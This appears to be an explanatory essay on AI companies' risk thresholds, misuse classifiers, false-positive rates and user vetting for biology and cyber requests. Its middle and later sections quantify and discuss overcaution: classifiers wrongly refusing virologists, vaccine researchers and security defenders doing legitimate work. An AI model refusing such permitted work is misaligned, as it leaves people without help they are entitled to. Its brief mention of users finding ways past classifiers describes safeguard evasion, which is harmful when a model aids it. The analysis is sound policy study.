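An estimate can also be too uncertain to show whether a company has crossed a threshold. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR put the pace at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't narrow that range themselves. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible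 interpretations.

### Where the thresholds stand now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The version in force since July keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum and includes a threshold for models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological or chemical weapons. Instead of adding further fixed levels, Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely.

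Anthropic explained that it can't specify far in advance which tests will be decisive, and that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. An argument can include new kinds of evidence when an old test is no longer informative, but it is much harder for outsiders to check than a fixed requirement. Anthropic also concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts who advised Governor Newsom, made a related recommendation for laws, that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value.

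The companies' thresholds differ. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets. OpenAI also has a higher "Critical" level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It postponed deciding on one in 2025 and left cyberattacks out of its 2026 policy, though it still tests whether its models can carry them out. The same model could trigger safeguards at OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind.

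Anterola and colleagues propose translating all of these into one unit, the harm a model would add in a year. For each kind of attack, expected harm is

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm when it does. The model's contribution is the difference between this product with the model and without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs a million dollars, or 50 million in all. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the total becomes 160 million, so the model has added 110 million.

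They then multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online service, higher for a model anyone can download, and lower for access limited to vetted users. Starting from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime a year, they calculate that a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law. This implies that public release would add around $67 billion a year.

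The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, as placeholders for better data. The cybercrime estimate alone ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which could put the 1.5% anywhere from about 0.75% to 7.5%. California's $1 billion figure also refers to a single incident, not a year's total. For biology, the researchers found too little evidence to propose any number. Their method is currently more useful for showing which facts are missing than for setting a threshold.

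Their proposed trigger for cyber safeguards needs no dollar figures. A model would cross it when the lower end of the confidence interval for its rate of complete attacks is above zero. They chose an interval so that one lucky attempt would not be enough to cross the trigger, but they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after a single success in any number of attempts. Requiring two or three successes would do what they intended.

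### How a request classifier works

Once a model needs safeguards, the company has to decide which requests the model should answer. Some are *dual-use requests*, which look the same whether or not the person asking means harm. A system administrator might ask whether some code contains an exploitable flaw in order to repair it, and a thief could send the same message. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner might both ask how a virus enters a cell.

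Anthropic uses classifiers, which are also language models, to check both what users send and what the model writes. Engineers first wrote a document called a constitution, which sorts uses into prohibited ones, clearly harmless ones, and ones that may be legitimate but are related to the danger. They used it to generate artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Checking the output as well as the input helps because a harmless-looking question can produce a dangerous answer. Anthropic designed the output classifier to update its score as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway. Slower systems review conversations afterwards. They are more accurate because they don't have to work in real time, but they can't withdraw an answer the user has already received.

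The first classifiers covered only biological weapons. Experts had told Anthropic that weapons work takes many difficult steps and often fails, so the classifiers were meant to stop long sequences of help, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

Better training data can reduce detection errors, such as mistaking a brewer's question about yeast for weapons research, but not proxy errors, such as blocking a vaccine designer's question about how a pathogen spreads.

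### A small error rate over many requests

In its 2025 report, Anthropic called false positives "inevitable" and expected them to affect a narrow range of traffic, but gave no rate. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who developed the classifiers, had already published a rate for an earlier research version. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the model refused about 19 more with the classifiers than without them, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a redesigned version.

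Even these low rates would block many harmless requests on a large service. If a service handles 100 million requests a day, it wrongly blocks 50,000 of them at 0.05% and 380,000 at 0.38%. Suppose 100 requests a day come from people who would use the answer in an attack, and the classifier stops 95. At the lower rate, about one block in 530 stops an attacker, because harmful requests are as rare here as deceptive accounts were in the first section's example, or far rarer. Spending five minutes reviewing each block at that rate would take about 4,200 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 500 people.

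An error rate measured over all requests also hides who is wrongly blocked. People who ask for recipes almost never are. If one request in 200 concerns the kind of biology the classifier looks for, there are 500,000 such requests a day, and the 50,000 wrongful blocks make up 10% of them. A virologist who sends 40 such requests a week would then have about a 1.5% chance of getting through a week without a refusal, even though the company could truthfully publish an error rate of 0.05%. To judge a classifier, outsiders need the error rate among biologists' requests.

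Cybersecurity needs its own denominator for the same reason, but that denominator is harder to define because ordinary programmers routinely look for flaws in their code. In 2026 OpenAI began using a less capable model to answer some programming requests that its systems flagged as risky, instead of refusing them. This disrupts an honest user's work less than a refusal would, but a user who doesn't notice the switch won't complain, so the company may learn of fewer mistakes.

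In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that there were several such cases that year and that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. The company presumably had much more to go on than a single question. If the work was legitimate, the scientists lost a research tool, not just an answer, over a suspicion that would be very hard to disprove. More laboratories will probably meet refusals, since Anthropic has strengthened the safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that could also be used for weapons (Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked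 Misuse of Its AI*, 2026).

### Checking who is asking

If a company can't tell from a request whether the sender is a defender or an attacker, it can look for evidence about the sender. Anthropic exempts some customers from some of its classifiers. To qualify, an organisation needs an existing relationship with the company, proof that it is legitimate, basic security measures and a history of following the usage policy. Anthropic keeps monitoring these customers and can turn the classifiers back on. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, is open to a wider range of applicants. Individual security workers can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams.

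Anthropic's conditions suit a large drug company or a university that already pays for the service. They exclude a new company with no history and a graduate student whose university has not applied. A rule that accepts only organisations also excludes a volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of firms rely on. Checking individuals' identities admits the volunteer but still excludes people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

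Verification shows who someone is and perhaps where they work, but not what they intend. Doing scientific work does not settle the question of intent either, as in the case of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked. A thief can take over a verified account, and a dishonest employee can misuse access that a company obtained for a team.

To meet the 1.5% target that Anterola and colleagues calculated, such a programme would have to stop 70% of the misuse that got past vetting, even if vetting turned away 95% of would-be attackers. They stress that nobody has shown that any existing programme achieves this. An auditor would need to know how often vetting admits the wrong people, how often outsiders take over accounts and how often monitoring fails.

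Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have public bodies instead of companies decide who can use which models. Anyone could use limited models for learning, anonymously if they wished. Researchers and developers would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable. Researchers would not have to apply separately to each company under criteria that suit its business. But the system would also create official records of who uses powerful AI for what, which would deter some researchers more than an occasional refusal. A model cannot be recalled once anyone can download it, so Toh and Jain would not allow developers to publish the most capable ones.

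### How strict to be

The case for strict blocking rests on the size of the possible harm. If a pandemic would cost a trillion dollars and a refusal would cost a user ten dollars' worth of time, the first section's break-even ratio implies that a company should refuse any request with more than one chance in 100 billion of leading to a pandemic.

That would rule out most of biology, which suggests that ten dollars is too low an estimate of the harm of refusing an honest user. Refusals can also delay honest research, which has a small chance of an enormous benefit, such as a vaccine that is ready a month earlier. The ratio also assumes that blocking prevents the whole harm, although some attackers would find the same help elsewhere. Strict blocking is still easy to defend for the narrow set of requests that bear directly on making a weapon, because few honest people need those answers, but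 it becomes harder to defend as it covers more requests.

A classifier that misses some dangerous requests can still stop a weapons project that needs many answers. If a project needs ten dangerous answers and the classifier misses one dangerous request in five, all ten requests get through in about one in ten million projects. The true chance is higher because someone who finds a way past the classifier can often reuse it. Anthropic pays outsiders to report such gaps so that it can close them. The same multiplication also hurts honest work. A vaccine project that needs ten answers, each with a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked, has only a 35% chance of getting all of them at the first attempt.

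In cybersecurity the case against strict blocking is stronger. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a defender who finds one can repair it before anyone exploits it. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. A classifier that refused such work would have left those flaws for others to find. Honest users are also most likely to accept a refusal, while criminals will look for another model. A strict rule could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers.

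Some AI-assisted cyberattacks could do catastrophic damage, for instance to a power grid, so safeguards should still block some requests. But there is a case for narrower blocks and faster verification than in biology. A vaccine laboratory can usually plan around a week of vetting, but an administrator who finds intruders on a hospital's network on a Saturday night can't wait until Monday for account approval.
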